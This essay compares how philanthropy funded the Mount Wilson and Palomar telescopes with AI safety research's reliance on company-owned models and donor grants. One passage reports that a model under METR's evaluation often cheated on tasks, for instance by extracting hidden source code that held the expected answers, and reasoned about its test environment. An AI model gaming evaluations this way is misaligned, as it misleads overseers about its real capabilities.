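# Who owns the instrument: philanthropic telescopes and AI safety's reliance on company models

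## Paying for an instrument, owning it and using it

In the first half of the twentieth century, American philanthropists paid for the largest telescopes in the world. Philanthropists now also fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), much of which depends on models that companies own. Both groups of researchers have relied on donations and very expensive equipment, but their relationships with the organisations that own the equipment are quite different.

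Edwin Hubble is the best-known case on the astronomers' side. According to Linda Hall Library's *Edwin Hubble* (2023), he joined the staff of the Mount Wilson Observatory in California in 1919, two years after its 100-inch Hooker telescope, then the largest in the world, went into use. The observatory belonged to his employer, the Carnegie Institution, a research body that the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie had endowed. On the night of 5–6 October 1923, Hubble exposed a photographic plate of the Andromeda Galaxy for 45 minutes. The institution, now called Carnegie Science, still has the plate in its archive. Hubble first marked a point of light "N", for nova, then crossed the letter out and wrote "VAR!" when he realised that the star varied in brightness like a Cepheid, a type of pulsating star that astronomers use to measure distance. The discovery established that Andromeda is a galaxy separate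 from our own.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's staff never held a copy of the model, but sent it tasks and received its answers over the internet through an API. OpenAI gave them more access than an ordinary customer gets, including the model's raw "chain of thought", the text in which it reasons before it answers. In exchange METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of this review, and that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material. It also acknowledges that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal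 oversight.

Hubble's employer owned his telescope, whereas the main instrument of METR's staff belongs to another organisation, whose product they are judging. "Instrument dependence" here means the position of researchers whose main instrument belongs to an organisation they do not control. It is common among outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes their access to the leading systems as dependent on the developer's discretion, and notes that access before a model's release has rarely begun more than a few weeks ahead of launch. Developers can offer better terms, but evaluators still depend on their decision to do so. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that in October 2026 OpenAI's competitor Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessors and agreed that METR could publish without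 prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

### What safety researchers study

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen set out the harms that most concern the field's largest funder. People might misuse AI to design biological weapons or to entrench an authoritarian government, humanity might lose control of AI agents, and the technology might change faster than institutions can respond. Some safety work concerns laws and treaties and needs no model, but much of the technical work does. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, describes alignment research as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent and remains under human control. Researchers cannot get far with this unless they can experiment on capable models.

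A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, over enormous quantities of data until the outputs become useful. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, inspect its workings and alter it. Training and running a model both take computing power (compute), most of which comes from chips called GPUs. A model is therefore expensive to train, and there is a further cost each time somebody uses it.

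A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. The companies that make frontier models mostly keep the weights to themselves. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download and study without asking the developer. METR evaluated two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 without the company's involvement, because DeepSeek had published the weights.

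Even the companies that make large AI models have to study them by experiment to understand them fully. The NDIF project (the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American facility for experiments on large models) points out that training produces these systems automatically from data, whereas a programmer designs ordinary software line by line. The makers know the training procedure and can read every weight, but they do not know in any detail why the finished model behaves as it does.

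Whether that makes a model an instrument depends on who is using it. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across the academic disciplines, classes them as instruments alongside microscopes and gene sequencers. A chemist who uses a model to search the literature is using an instrument in this sense. In Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*, David Bau, the computer scientist who leads NDIF, instead compares the project's method to running an AI with its head in an MRI machine. In this comparison, the model is the patient and the software and hardware around it are the scanner.

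Safety researchers need both a model's weights and enough compute to run them, because they can observe the model's behaviour only while it runs. For their purposes, the weights and compute together are the counterpart of a working telescope, and this is the sense in which a model can count as a scientific instrument here.

### Where the comparison with telescopes fails

Ownership gives an AI company more power over research than it gave the owner of an observatory, because the company's model is both the instrument and the object of study. The Carnegie Institution could refuse an astronomer the use of the 100-inch telescope, but the astronomer could still observe Andromeda, if less well, with a smaller telescope elsewhere. A researcher who is refused access to a company's model can study an open-weight model instead, but the findings may not hold for the model that the company has deployed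 to millions of people.

Unlike a star, a model can also change its behavior in response to being tested. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. METR regards neither number as a robust measurement. Its staff also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment.

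A model is also a product. Its owner sells access to it, and so has reasons to hide its workings from competitors and to run it in whatever way serves customers most cheaply. According to Northeastern University, Bau said in 2024 that commercial services, for efficiency, return an answer without exposing the computation that led to it, which makes them unsuitable for answering scientific questions about how models work. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that the American AI industry lags behind foreign competitors because it blocks the access that such research requires. Security is a reason to restrict access, since nobody can recall weights once they have leaked. The 100-inch telescope raised no comparable problem, because it was not a product and a thief could not copy it.

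Any number of laboratories can hold the same open-weight model if they can pay for the hardware, whereas only one institution could own the Hooker telescope. But telescopes keep their rank much longer than models do. The 100-inch Hooker remained the world's largest for 32 years, by Linda Hall Library's count. METR's record of its evaluations lists OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024, o1-preview the following month and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Buying a great telescope therefore supported a generation of leading research, but a donor who paid for one frontier model would soon have to decide whether to pay for the next.

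These differences limit the comparison. It can help with questions about money, ownership and control, but it is a poor guide to what researchers will discover or how long an instrument will stay useful.

### Operating institutions and grant-making foundations

Philanthropic bodies differ in whether they own the equipment they fund. An operating institution employs researchers and owns their equipment, as the Carnegie Institution did. A grant-making foundation pays other organisations to do the work. Its money may buy a telescope or a rack of GPUs, but the recipient or a third party owns them. The foundation's influence comes from choosing recipients and attaching conditions to its grants.

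A recent example is Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and compute needs. Coefficient Giving can thus influence how large Resolution becomes and how much computing it can afford, but it does not employ Resolution's researchers. Other nonprofits draw on several foundations at once. The research group FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters.

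The main safety funders work chiefly through grants. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and attributes the new name to its growing work with other donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna finance it through their foundation, Good Ventures, and it began to fund AI safety in 2015. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The best overview of the other funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). It estimates that 2026 funding will include about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, $200 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy,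 and around $100 million each from Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation. It also lists $64 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz too, and $20 million from Schmidt Sciences. Manifund describes many of its numbers as best guesses, and some money is counted twice where one funder gives through another.

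The growth is recent. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropy for climate change in 2023 was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. Donors who made decisions about models and computing before then had much smaller budgets than the figures for 2026 suggest.

### Four questions and two claims

The statement that philanthropy "paid for" an instrument can mean several things. Four questions separate them, and they apply to telescopes and models alike:

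1. Who paid to build it? For a model this means the salaries of its developers and the compute for training.
2. Who held title to it? The legal owner can lend the instrument, sell it or shut it down. With AI the question has two parts, because a company may own a model's weights while it rents the chips.
3. Who paid to run it? An observatory needs staff and maintenance every year, and a model needs compute for every answer.
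4. Who decided on its use? Someone allots the observing time, or determines who may query a model and what they may publish afterwards.

One organisation may be the answer to all four questions, as the Carnegie Institution nearly is for Hubble's telescope. OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Sol, owns it and set the terms on which METR could use it, but the running costs of outside evaluation are shared. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the small units of text by which companies meter the use of their models). It names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have supplied access and tokens. The companies therefore bear part of the cost of testing their own models. Donors pay for much of the rest, and METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026.

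At NDIF, who owns the instrument depends on which part is meant. The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million for the project. Northeastern University builds the software, the GPUs are at a University of Illinois computing centre, and the models come from companies such as Meta and Mistral AI, which paid to train them.

Popular histories of the telescopes tend to cover only who paid for them. Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, credits Carnegie money with the 60-inch and 100-inch telescopes on Mount Wilson, and $6 million of Rockefeller funding in 1928 with the 200-inch on Palomar Mountain. It presents the three together as products of private philanthropy and does not mention who held title to them. Readers of such accounts can easily conclude that the patrons owned the telescopes, which is the first of two common claims.

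The second claim is that AI safety philanthropy never paid for frontier models or computing, and funded people and their research while companies built the machines. If both claims were true, instrument dependence would have a simple explanation, which is that safety donors, unlike earlier donors, did not buy the instruments their scientists needed. The first claim can be tested against the history of Mount Wilson and Palomar. The second can be tested against OpenAI's years as a nonprofit, the shares in Anthropic bought by donors concerned about safety, and what nonprofits have spent on their own computing.

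## Mount Wilson: an observatory owned by Carnegie's own institution

George Ellery Hale, who founded the Mount Wilson Observatory, was good at persuading rich men to buy telescopes. As a student he invented an instrument for photographing outbursts of gas at the edge of the Sun. He then found a wealthy citizen to pay for the University of Chicago's Yerkes Observatory. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Who Was George Ellery Hale?*, the observatory's 40-inch telescope of 1897 is still the largest successful one of its type.

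The Yerkes telescope gathered light with a lens. A larger lens would have sagged under its own weight, unless it was so thick that it absorbed too much light. A mirror can rest on supports across its back, so Hale wanted his next large telescope to be a reflector. Simmons, in *Building the 60-inch Telescope*, writes that Hale's father bought a 60-inch glass disk in 1894 and gave it to the University of Chicago on condition that it receive a suitable mounting and building. His father had also promised to pay for the grinding, but he died, and the disk lay in the basement at Yerkes while Hale looked for another patron.

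### From an expedition to a department

Andrew Carnegie founded the Carnegie Institution of Washington in January 1902 with $10 million, more than the research endowments of all American universities combined. Hale was one of its original advisers (*Archives*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2002). He remarked at the time that a large endowment purely for research "seemed almost too good to be true". That same year, he asked the Institution for a solar observatory, with a 60-inch reflector for studying the stars as part of a "larger plan".

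The Institution committed to Mount Wilson in stages. Hale went there in 1903 and set up a solar station with $30,000 of his own money, according to Invention & Technology's *Reflected Glory*. The following year the Institution gave him $10,000 to bring a solar telescope from Yerkes to the mountain as an expedition. According to *Mount Wilson*, a history Caltech published in 1948, the expedition went well, and the Institution made Mount Wilson one of its own departments, with an initial grant of $150,000. Hale heard the news in December 1904.

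Two histories by the American Institute of Physics differ on the Institution's early commitment. One gives $150,000 and a promise of $300,000 more, while the other, *Rebirth of the Reflector*, gives a single grant of $300,000. The accounts in the Carnegie Institution of Washington's *Year Book No. 6* (1908) show what the observatory received in its first three financial years, each ending in October.

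| Financial year | Allotted to Mount Wilson | Allotted to all departments and large projects | Mount Wilson's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | $150,000 | $302,700 | 50% |
| 1906 | $150,000 | $459,450 | 33% |
| 1907 | $92,500 | $519,786 | 18% |

The observatory's share fell partly because the Institution was setting up other departments. In 1907 the Institution's laboratories for geophysics and for nutrition each received more than Mount Wilson did. The observatory's $92,500 was about an eighth of the $735,681 that the Institution allotted that year, including small grants, publications and administration. The annual sums mix construction with running costs, because Hale's staff were still building the observatory. By October 1907 its buildings, instruments and equipment had cost $279,605, which was 43 per cent of what the Institution had spent on all property and equipment.

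### The 60-inch and 100-inch telescopes

With the Institution's money, Hale could at last use his father's disk. He gave the job of shaping it into a mirror to George Ritchey, an optician he had hired in 1896. From the autumn of 1905, Ritchey's workshop in Pasadena spent nearly two years bringing the surface to within a few millionths of an inch of the right shape. In April 1907, when the mirror was almost finished, something in a polishing compound scratched it all over, and the opticians had to grind it back and shape it again. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 had damaged the ironworks that was building the mounting, and strikes delayed delivery by further months. Mule teams hauled 150 tons of material for the building and dome up the mountain. The telescope went into use on 13 December 1908 and, by Simmons's reckoning, gathered more than twice as much light as any earlier one.

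The Institution had spent $155,940 on instruments and workshop equipment for the whole observatory by October 1907. The 60-inch had therefore cost roughly that much at most by then, excluding the dome and the donated disk.

Hale began planning a larger telescope before the 60-inch was finished. In 1906 John D. Hooker, a Los Angeles businessman, promised $45,000 for casting and grinding a 100-inch mirror. The French glassworks at Saint-Gobain sent a disk in late 1908, but it was full of small bubbles. Ritchey and Hooker both thought it worthless, according to EBSCO's *Hooker Telescope Is Installed on Mount Wilson*, and Hooker refused to give any more money. The telescope still bears his name, although his $45,000 was less than a tenth of its eventual cost.

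The Institution could not easily have made up the difference from its income. Its president had reported in 1907 that existing work already needed nearly all of it. The trustees' general appropriations for 1908, covering every department, were $529,940, and Hale's estimate for the 100-inch telescope alone was half a million dollars. Carnegie added $2 million to the endowment in December 1907. After visiting Mount Wilson in 1910, he gave another $10 million and recommended that the Institution press on with the work there. Hale and Hooker had also appealed to him directly, and he persuaded the Institution to pay for the telescope. According to Carnegie Science, he also set aside $30,000 for Mount Wilson at the time of the second $10 million. The endowment spared Hale from raising money for the observatory every year, but he still needed Carnegie's help to fund the 100-inch telescope.

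The mirror's quality remained in doubt until the Institution's own staff examined it. EBSCO credits tests by Walter Adams, one of Hale's astronomers, while Caltech's history credits a geophysicist from another part of the Institution. Hale ordered the polishing to begin in 1910, over Ritchey's objections, and the work took about six years. The mirror reached the mountain in July 1917, and astronomers first used the telescope that November. It was in regular use by 1919, late and over budget, having cost more than half a million dollars.

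### Who designed the telescopes

Hale decided what kind of telescopes to build and how large they should be. He left much of the detailed work to people whom the observatory employed. Ritchey designed and made the 60-inch mirror, and he and Hale chose to float the moving parts of the telescope in a trough of mercury, which carried about 95 per cent of their weight. Earlier attempts by other astronomers to use mercury in this way had not always succeeded. For the 100-inch, ASME's *#66 Mount Wilson Observatory, 100-inch Hooker Telescope* names another member of Hale's staff, Francis Pease, as chief designer and mechanical engineer. (ASME is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.)

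The histories attribute no part of either design to Carnegie. He gave money and strongly preferred that the Institution spend some of it on Mount Wilson. Hooker did take a technical position when he rejected the French disk, but Hale used it anyway and paid for the rest of the telescope with Carnegie money. Ritchey, as an employee, had less protection. After years of conflict with Hale, he lost his job once the telescope was complete.

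Hale also persuaded his patrons to accept that the spending would continue beyond a single telescope. He wrote in 1915 that an observatory exploring unfamiliar fields could have "no fixed and standard equipment", because its instruments had to develop along with its discoveries.

### Title, running costs and control

The Institution paid most of the cost of building the telescopes, with help from Hale's father and Hooker, and held title to them. The 1904 act of Congress that incorporated the Institution empowered it to buy property and construct buildings, and placed everything it owned under a board of trustees who would elect their own successors. Carnegie was not one of the trustees named in the act. The patron therefore owned the telescopes if "the patron" means Carnegie's institution, but Carnegie himself did not. Hooker did not own the telescope named after him either. The Institution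 was already listing it among its own investments by October 1907, at $16,634.

The Institution leased the land for its telescopes from the Mount Wilson Toll Road Company, which had bought 640 acres on the mountaintop for $800 in 1901, according to the *Mt. Wilson Historical Timeline*. The 1905 lease secured 40 acres for 99 years, far longer than the observatory's builders could expect to work there.

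The Institution paid the running costs from its income, most of which was interest on Carnegie's endowment. The trustees voted the appropriations each December, and the staff could spend only what the trustees had approved. Within those limits, the observatory's director ran the research. Hale was director until ill health forced him to resign in 1923. He also invited astronomers from other observatories to use the 60-inch. E. E. Barnard, who studied Mars and Saturn with it, and the Danish astronomer Ejnar Hertzsprung were among the first. But outsiders came as guests, and the observatory could turn them away.

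### Hubble's use of a permanent instrument

Edwin Hubble's work shows the value of an instrument that an astronomer's employer owned and maintained for decades. Astronomers had long disagreed about whether the spiral nebulae were clouds of gas within the Milky Way or separate galaxies. The staff at Mount Wilson began studying the nebulae within a year of the 60-inch telescope's completion. They found that Andromeda's spectrum resembled the Sun's and took the first photographs to show starlike points in the spirals, but they needed a larger telescope to settle the question.

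Hubble settled it with the Cepheid variable star that he identified on his plate of October 1923. As Carnegie Science's *The Universe Was Discovered Here* explains, he relied on a discovery by Henrietta Swan Leavitt at Harvard, who had found that the time a Cepheid takes to brighten and fade is related to its luminosity, the total light it gives off. An astronomer who measures the period can therefore work out the luminosity, *L*. The brightness that we observe from Earth, *F*, falls with the square of the star's distance, *d*:

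*F* = *L* / (4π*d*²), and so *d* = √(*L* / 4π*F*).

Measuring the star's period required more than one photograph. The Los Angeles Times' *Saving Mt. Wilson Observatory* (2023) describes how Hubble went through other plates in the observatory's Pasadena archive and saw that one point of light brightened and dimmed at regular intervals over several months. The star's calculated distance put it well outside the Milky Way. The archive now holds about 250,000 plates from Mount Wilson.

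Hubble's next major result, in 1929, was that galaxies recede faster the farther away they are. When a galaxy moves away from us, its light shifts towards the red end of the spectrum, and the size of the shift gives its speed. The relation is *v* = *H*₀*d*, where *v* is the galaxy's speed, *d* is its distance and *H*₀ is now called the Hubble constant. A universe expanding in every direction would produce this pattern. Such observations were slow because galaxies are faint. In 1909, some photographs of galaxies and star clusters with the 60-inch needed exposures of 11 hours.

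Ownership only partly explains these discoveries. Leavitt's work came from another institution, and the 100-inch would have been the best telescope for Hubble's purposes whoever owned it. But Hubble was on the staff from 1919 until his death in 1953 and could use the same telescope and archive throughout. This continuity helped other long projects too. By 1948 the observatory had photographed the Sun almost daily for about 40 years.

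Astronomers who hoped to revive the 100-inch telescope in the 1980s made a similar case for private operation. The Los Angeles Times' *Private Group Plans to Reopen Mt. Wilson Observatory* reported that publicly owned telescopes had to serve so many astronomers that most successful applicants received a few days at most, whereas a private owner could give a few researchers the use of a telescope for several years. The astronomers were seeking donations, but their claim fits what Hubble and his colleagues had been able to do.

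### The Institution leaves

A single owner could also decide to stop running the observatory. Preston (2004), who was director when it closed, recalls in *Mount Wilson Staff Reaction to Light Pollution* that by 1950 the staff had accepted that the lights of Los Angeles would spoil their sky. Those who studied faint objects moved their work to Palomar, which the Institution operated jointly with Caltech until 1980, while others chose projects that could be done under a bright sky. The Institution invested little in the ageing equipment on Mount Wilson.

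The Carnegie Institution was investing instead in Las Campanas, a dark site in Chile where it established an observatory in 1969. The next year Mr and Mrs Crawford Greenewalt gave $1.5 million towards a telescope there of 60 inches or more. Caltech reported that the Institution had decided to add enough of its own money to make it a 100-inch. When the Institution considered Mount Wilson's future, it therefore owned another telescope as large as the Hooker, under a much better sky.

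In 1984 the Institution announced that it would close Mount Wilson on 1 July 1985 unless a suitable scientific organisation took over the costs. None did in time, and the 100-inch telescope shut down in June 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Eye on Sky Closes* put the site's running costs at about $750,000 a year and described Las Campanas as a competitor for the same funds. In 1986 the Institution announced plans to build a 320-inch telescope in Chile with two universities and to pay half the cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Giant U.S. Telescope to Be Built in Chile*.

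Accounts of the decision differ in emphasis. Preston attributes the outcome to the city's lights. In 1987, however, Carnegie officials and several astronomers said that the main reason was the commitment to Las Campanas, and that light pollution was a lesser one. The two explanations are compatible, because light pollution made Chile the better place for a large new telescope, and the Institution could not afford to develop Las Campanas while maintaining Mount Wilson.

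The decision made sense for the Institution, but some astronomers still had good uses for Mount Wilson. Ray Weymann, a Carnegie astronomer, called the site ideal for studying brighter objects, and the air above it is unusually steady, which keeps images sharp. The astrophysicist who had the last night on the 100-inch had been studying objects too small to be stars, as part of a search for planets outside the solar system. He used the night for a farewell ceremony instead, pointing the telescope at the star Capella. The telescope remained useful for work like his, but its owner wanted to spend the money elsewhere, and The Scientist's *Private Institute Briefs* noted that no federal money was available to replace it. The Institution still let scientists with outside funding use the 60-inch and the solar telescopes.

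The Carnegie Institution could not simply close the observatory, because its agreement with the US Forest Service requires the site to remain active in research, astronomy or education, or be dismantled completely. Demolition would have been expensive. In 1986 a group of former employees, scientists and enthusiasts formed the nonprofit Mount Wilson Institute to rescue the observatory. Carnegie's executive committee said in 1987, when the institute had $2,000 in the bank, that it would transfer title once the institute had enough money. The institute took over management about four years after it was founded.

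The institute still ran the observatory in 2023, when the Los Angeles Times put its annual budget at between $800,000 and $1 million, nearly all of it from ticketed events such as concerts and public viewing nights. The institute had three full-time employees, all maintenance workers and groundskeepers, and relied on volunteers for most other work, including operating the 60-inch and 100-inch telescopes. Some research continues on the mountain. Astronomers have used the 100-inch to test methods of sharpening images, according to the University of Alabama's *Telescopes I've Seen*, and Georgia State University built an array of six telescopes there to study objects bright enough to observe despite the city's lights.

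## Palomar: a telescope paid for by Rockefeller boards and owned by Caltech

In 1928 George Ellery Hale, the retired director of Mount Wilson, asked the International Education Board to pay for a telescope with a 200-inch mirror, twice as wide as the Hooker telescope's. The board, which John D. Rockefeller Jr. had founded in 1923, pledged $6 million, which Palomar Observatory's *The Rockefeller Foundation Grant* puts at about $90 million in 2020 dollars. The money went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), although many of the astronomers who planned the telescope worked for the Carnegie Institution.

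The new telescope's mirror would be twice as wide as the Hooker telescope's, so it would collect four times as much light. Because brightness falls with the square of distance, astronomers could detect the same kind of star or galaxy twice as far away, in a volume of space eight times as large. Hale gave the board this eightfold gain as a minimum and thought twentyfold or more was very likely. He expected a shorter focal length and a better mirror material to concentrate starlight about ten times as strongly as the Hooker telescope did. His letters are in the Rockefeller Archive Center's *California Institute of Technology*, a file of the board's papers from 1926 to 1931.

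### Why the money went to Caltech

The board's purpose favoured a university as the telescope's owner. *International Education Board records, 1910-1964*, Empire ADC's guide to the board's papers, describes how it promoted education around the world through grants to universities and fellowships for individuals. Caltech taught students and planned a graduate school of astrophysics to go with the telescope, whereas the Carnegie Institution existed for research.

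Wickliffe Rose, the board's president until he retired in 1928, also wanted the telescope to draw on both organisations. According to Hale, Rose insisted on a site within a few hours' ride of Pasadena, close to Caltech's physics and chemistry laboratories and to the astronomers and instruments of Mount Wilson. Caltech could not carry out this plan alone, so its head, the physicist Robert Millikan, asked the Carnegie Institution to cooperate before he formally applied for the grant.

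After his executive committee voted on the request, the Institution's president, John Merriam, agreed that his staff would help build a telescope the Institution would not own. Max Mason, a physicist who advised the Rockefeller boards on science and later became president of the Rockefeller Foundation, described the reply as "entirely favorable" in a 1934 memorandum held at the Rockefeller Archive Center. Mason was defending the arrangement when he wrote this, but the board's November 1928 letter to Millikan also cited Merriam's written acceptance. According to Palomar Observatory, Elihu Root, who chaired the Institution's board, gave the grant important support.

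Carnegie Institution staff did much of the work. John Anderson of Mount Wilson became the project's executive officer, and Francis Pease, who had designed the Hooker telescope, began work on the new mounting. Arthur Day, who ran the Institution's geophysical laboratory in Washington, inspected the glass.

The Rockefeller Archive Center's overview of the project says that the board approved this enormous grant with very little discussion, but its trustees did argue about the site. In September 1928 the executive committee asked that a committee including foreign astronomers choose the site on scientific merit, without geographical limits. Harlow Shapley, the director of Harvard's observatory, told one of the board's officers that the best place was undoubtedly in the southern hemisphere, where the sky is richer. Hale argued that smaller telescopes needed to survey the southern sky first, and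 that the 200-inch could move south later if necessary. His main objection was that the telescope had to be "a living and growing thing", which a large group of investigators would keep improving, whereas one or two assistants usually ran the stations in South Africa.

The trustees gave way in October and left the choice to Caltech's existing committee, on the understanding that the site would be within a night's ride of Pasadena. Anderson had devised a test of the air at each candidate site, in which an observer measured how far a star's image jumped about in a small telescope at a magnification of 600. Early results favoured Palomar Mountain, where the air seemed somewhat steadier than on Mount Wilson and the sky was much darker.

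### Six million dollars in instalments

Caltech received the $6 million in stages. It estimated its needs for the months ahead, the board's executive committee set aside money to cover them, and Caltech reported what it had spent. The General Education Board's 1932 file at the Rockefeller Archive Center lists four allocations by the International Education Board: $215,000 in October 1928, $400,000 in June 1929, $460,000 in April 1930 and $580,000 in March 1931. These total $1,655,000, of which the board had paid out $1,390,201 by the spring of 1932.

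By then the International Education Board was winding down, having ended its active programme when Rose retired. The General Education Board, an older Rockefeller body that worked within the United States, took over the commitment. In April 1932 it authorised its executive committee to give Caltech up to $4,609,800, the original $6 million less what the International Education Board had already paid. Caltech agreed to release the International Education Board from its pledge once Caltech had the new one.

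Accounts of the gift differ because of the transfer. Philanthropy Roundtable's history of the International Education Board puts the board's contribution to the telescope at $1.4 million, but elsewhere the association gives the Rockefeller contribution as $6 million. The smaller figure matches what the board paid before the transfer, and the larger one is the whole pledge, including those early payments.

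The estimate that the General Education Board received in 1932 shows what the $6 million was for.

| Item | Estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and telescope mountings | $2,699,232 | 45% |
| Experiments and manufacture of mirrors, including the optical shop's equipment | $2,066,106 | 34% |
| Contingencies | $514,291 | 9% |
| Land and improvements | $350,000 | 6% |
| Other equipment | $241,787 | 4% |
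| Committee expenses | $128,584 | 2% |
| Total | $6,000,000 | 100% |

The estimate was nearly right, but the project ran late. Millikan recalled in 1935 that the planners had originally allowed twelve years, until about 1940. The Second World War stopped work on the mirror, and the opticians did not finish polishing it until 1947. Costs exceeded the pledge, and the Rockefeller Foundation made two further grants after the war.

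The Rockefeller Archive Center puts the two later grants at $500,000 in all, while Palomar Observatory puts them at $550,000. Neither gives the size of each grant. The observatory's total of $6.6 million covers the original pledge and the two later grants, which come to $6.55 million before rounding. Rockefeller bodies therefore committed either $6.5 million or $6.55 million, and the overrun was about 8 or 9 per cent of the original pledge.

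### What Caltech agreed to

In Agreement No. 430, dated 14 July 1932, the General Education Board agreed to pay for the site, the observatory, the telescope and the other costs of making them ready for use. It would provide the money from time to time, but "not more rapidly than developments of the project justify". In practice, Caltech had to show progress and present a budget before each release. The first release under the new board was $472,099, to last until January 1933.

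The agreement also released the board from any payments not yet due if at any stage "the construction of the telescope is not feasible". An early draft would have cancelled "any remainder" of the money. Thomas Debevoise, the board's lawyer, narrowed this so that Caltech could still collect what the board already owed and would not be left to pay for work the board had approved.

Another clause cancelled any amount not yet due by 1 January 1945. In February 1944, with the telescope still unfinished, the board extended the deadline to the end of 1946.

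The condition with the most lasting effect was that Caltech would "provide the funds required for the upkeep and maintenance of the Observatory". Caltech's trustees had already accepted this in July 1928, when they took full responsibility for building the telescope and promised to pay for its operation. The Rockefeller boards would spend millions of dollars on construction but would have no obligation to keep the observatory open afterwards.

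Palomar Observatory states that the grant gave Caltech ownership of the telescope and the observatory compound, and Mason's 1934 memorandum calls Caltech the future "legal owner". Caltech's trustees gave control of the project to a four-member Observatory Council: Hale, Millikan, the chemist Arthur Noyes and the Los Angeles banker Henry Robinson. None of them represented the boards. The council had to account for its spending at least every six months, but the agreement gave the boards no share in the telescope and no right to decide who would observe with it.

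Unlike the Carnegie Institution, the Rockefeller boards paid another organisation to build the observatory and kept no title to it, so the claim that patrons owned the great telescopes does not hold for Palomar. The boards also kept the Rockefeller name off the observatory, because they had a policy against using their founder's name in this way. The 200-inch telescope is named after Hale, although Hooker had a telescope named after him for a far smaller gift.

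### Fused quartz, then Pyrex

When the International Education Board made its pledge, nobody had made a mirror disk close to this size. Ordinary glass was unsuitable because it expands and contracts too much with temperature. When one part of a mirror is warmer than another, the reflecting surface bends and blurs the image. Hale and his advisers chose fused quartz because it expands very little.

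General Electric took on the work at its laboratory in West Lynn, Massachusetts, under the inventor Elihu Thomson. The company's president agreed to charge only the manufacturing cost. Thomson's staff planned to melt quartz sand into a thick disk, heat it to 990°C and spray a layer of clear quartz onto its face. They would then heat the disk above 1,120°C and cool it slowly to remove internal strain. They intended to practise on a 22-inch disk, then make disks of 60, 100 and finally 200 inches.

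By August 1928, the largest disk that Thomson's team had successfully surfaced was 11 inches across. A. L. Ellis, who worked with Thomson, told Hale that he expected to need four attempts to melt a good 60-inch disk. He estimated that the first eight months would cost $75,000 and bring the work to the 100-inch stage, but called this an educated guess. When officers of the board visited the laboratory in November, the team stressed to them that the work was experimental.

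The attempt to use fused quartz failed. The Rockefeller Archive Center's overview puts the spending on it at over $600,000, a tenth of the entire pledge and equal to more than a third of the $1,565,074 the whole project had spent by 1 December 1932. The boards could not recover this money, and the $6 million limit did not change.

Hale's council then turned to the Corning Glass Works in New York State, which made Pyrex, a glass that expands less than ordinary glass when heated but more than quartz. Corning's Pyrex for the telescope expanded by about 3.2 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so a 200-inch disk would widen by about 0.00064 inches for each degree of warming.

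In April 1932, Corning wrote to Hale to set out its understanding of the contract. It would make a series of increasingly large disks, including ones of 30, 60, 120 and 200 inches. The likely total cost was between $150,000 and $300,000, at most half of what had been spent on the quartz. Corning stressed that this was an estimate, not a quotation, because its experience was with disks less than 30 inches across. It was confident about the 60-inch disk, but warned that unforeseen difficulties might prevent it from making even the 120-inch.

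Corning would charge Caltech its actual costs, including overheads, plus 10 per cent for each successful disk, and the costs alone for a failed one. Caltech would own any major equipment Corning bought for the job and would pay the purchase price with no profit added. Either side could withdraw at any time, and Corning would still recover what it had spent.

This contract left nearly all the financial risk with Caltech, and so with the Rockefeller boards. Corning had little to lose or gain, since 10 per cent of its highest estimate was $30,000. A fixed price would have given Caltech more certainty, but a company that had never made a disk even a third as wide could hardly have quoted one without adding a large margin for failure.

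Making the disks in order of size let the council learn from each one before it paid for the next. In July 1932 Corning cast the 60-inch disk with a pattern of ribs on the back to save weight. After the disk cooled, Day measured the remaining strain at more than 30 points and found the annealing even better than he would have expected in a solid disk. His report strengthened the case for a ribbed 200-inch mirror. Walter Adams, Mount Wilson's director, had estimated that a solid quartz disk would weigh about 27 tons, while Millikan gave the weight of the Pyrex disk as about 16 tons.

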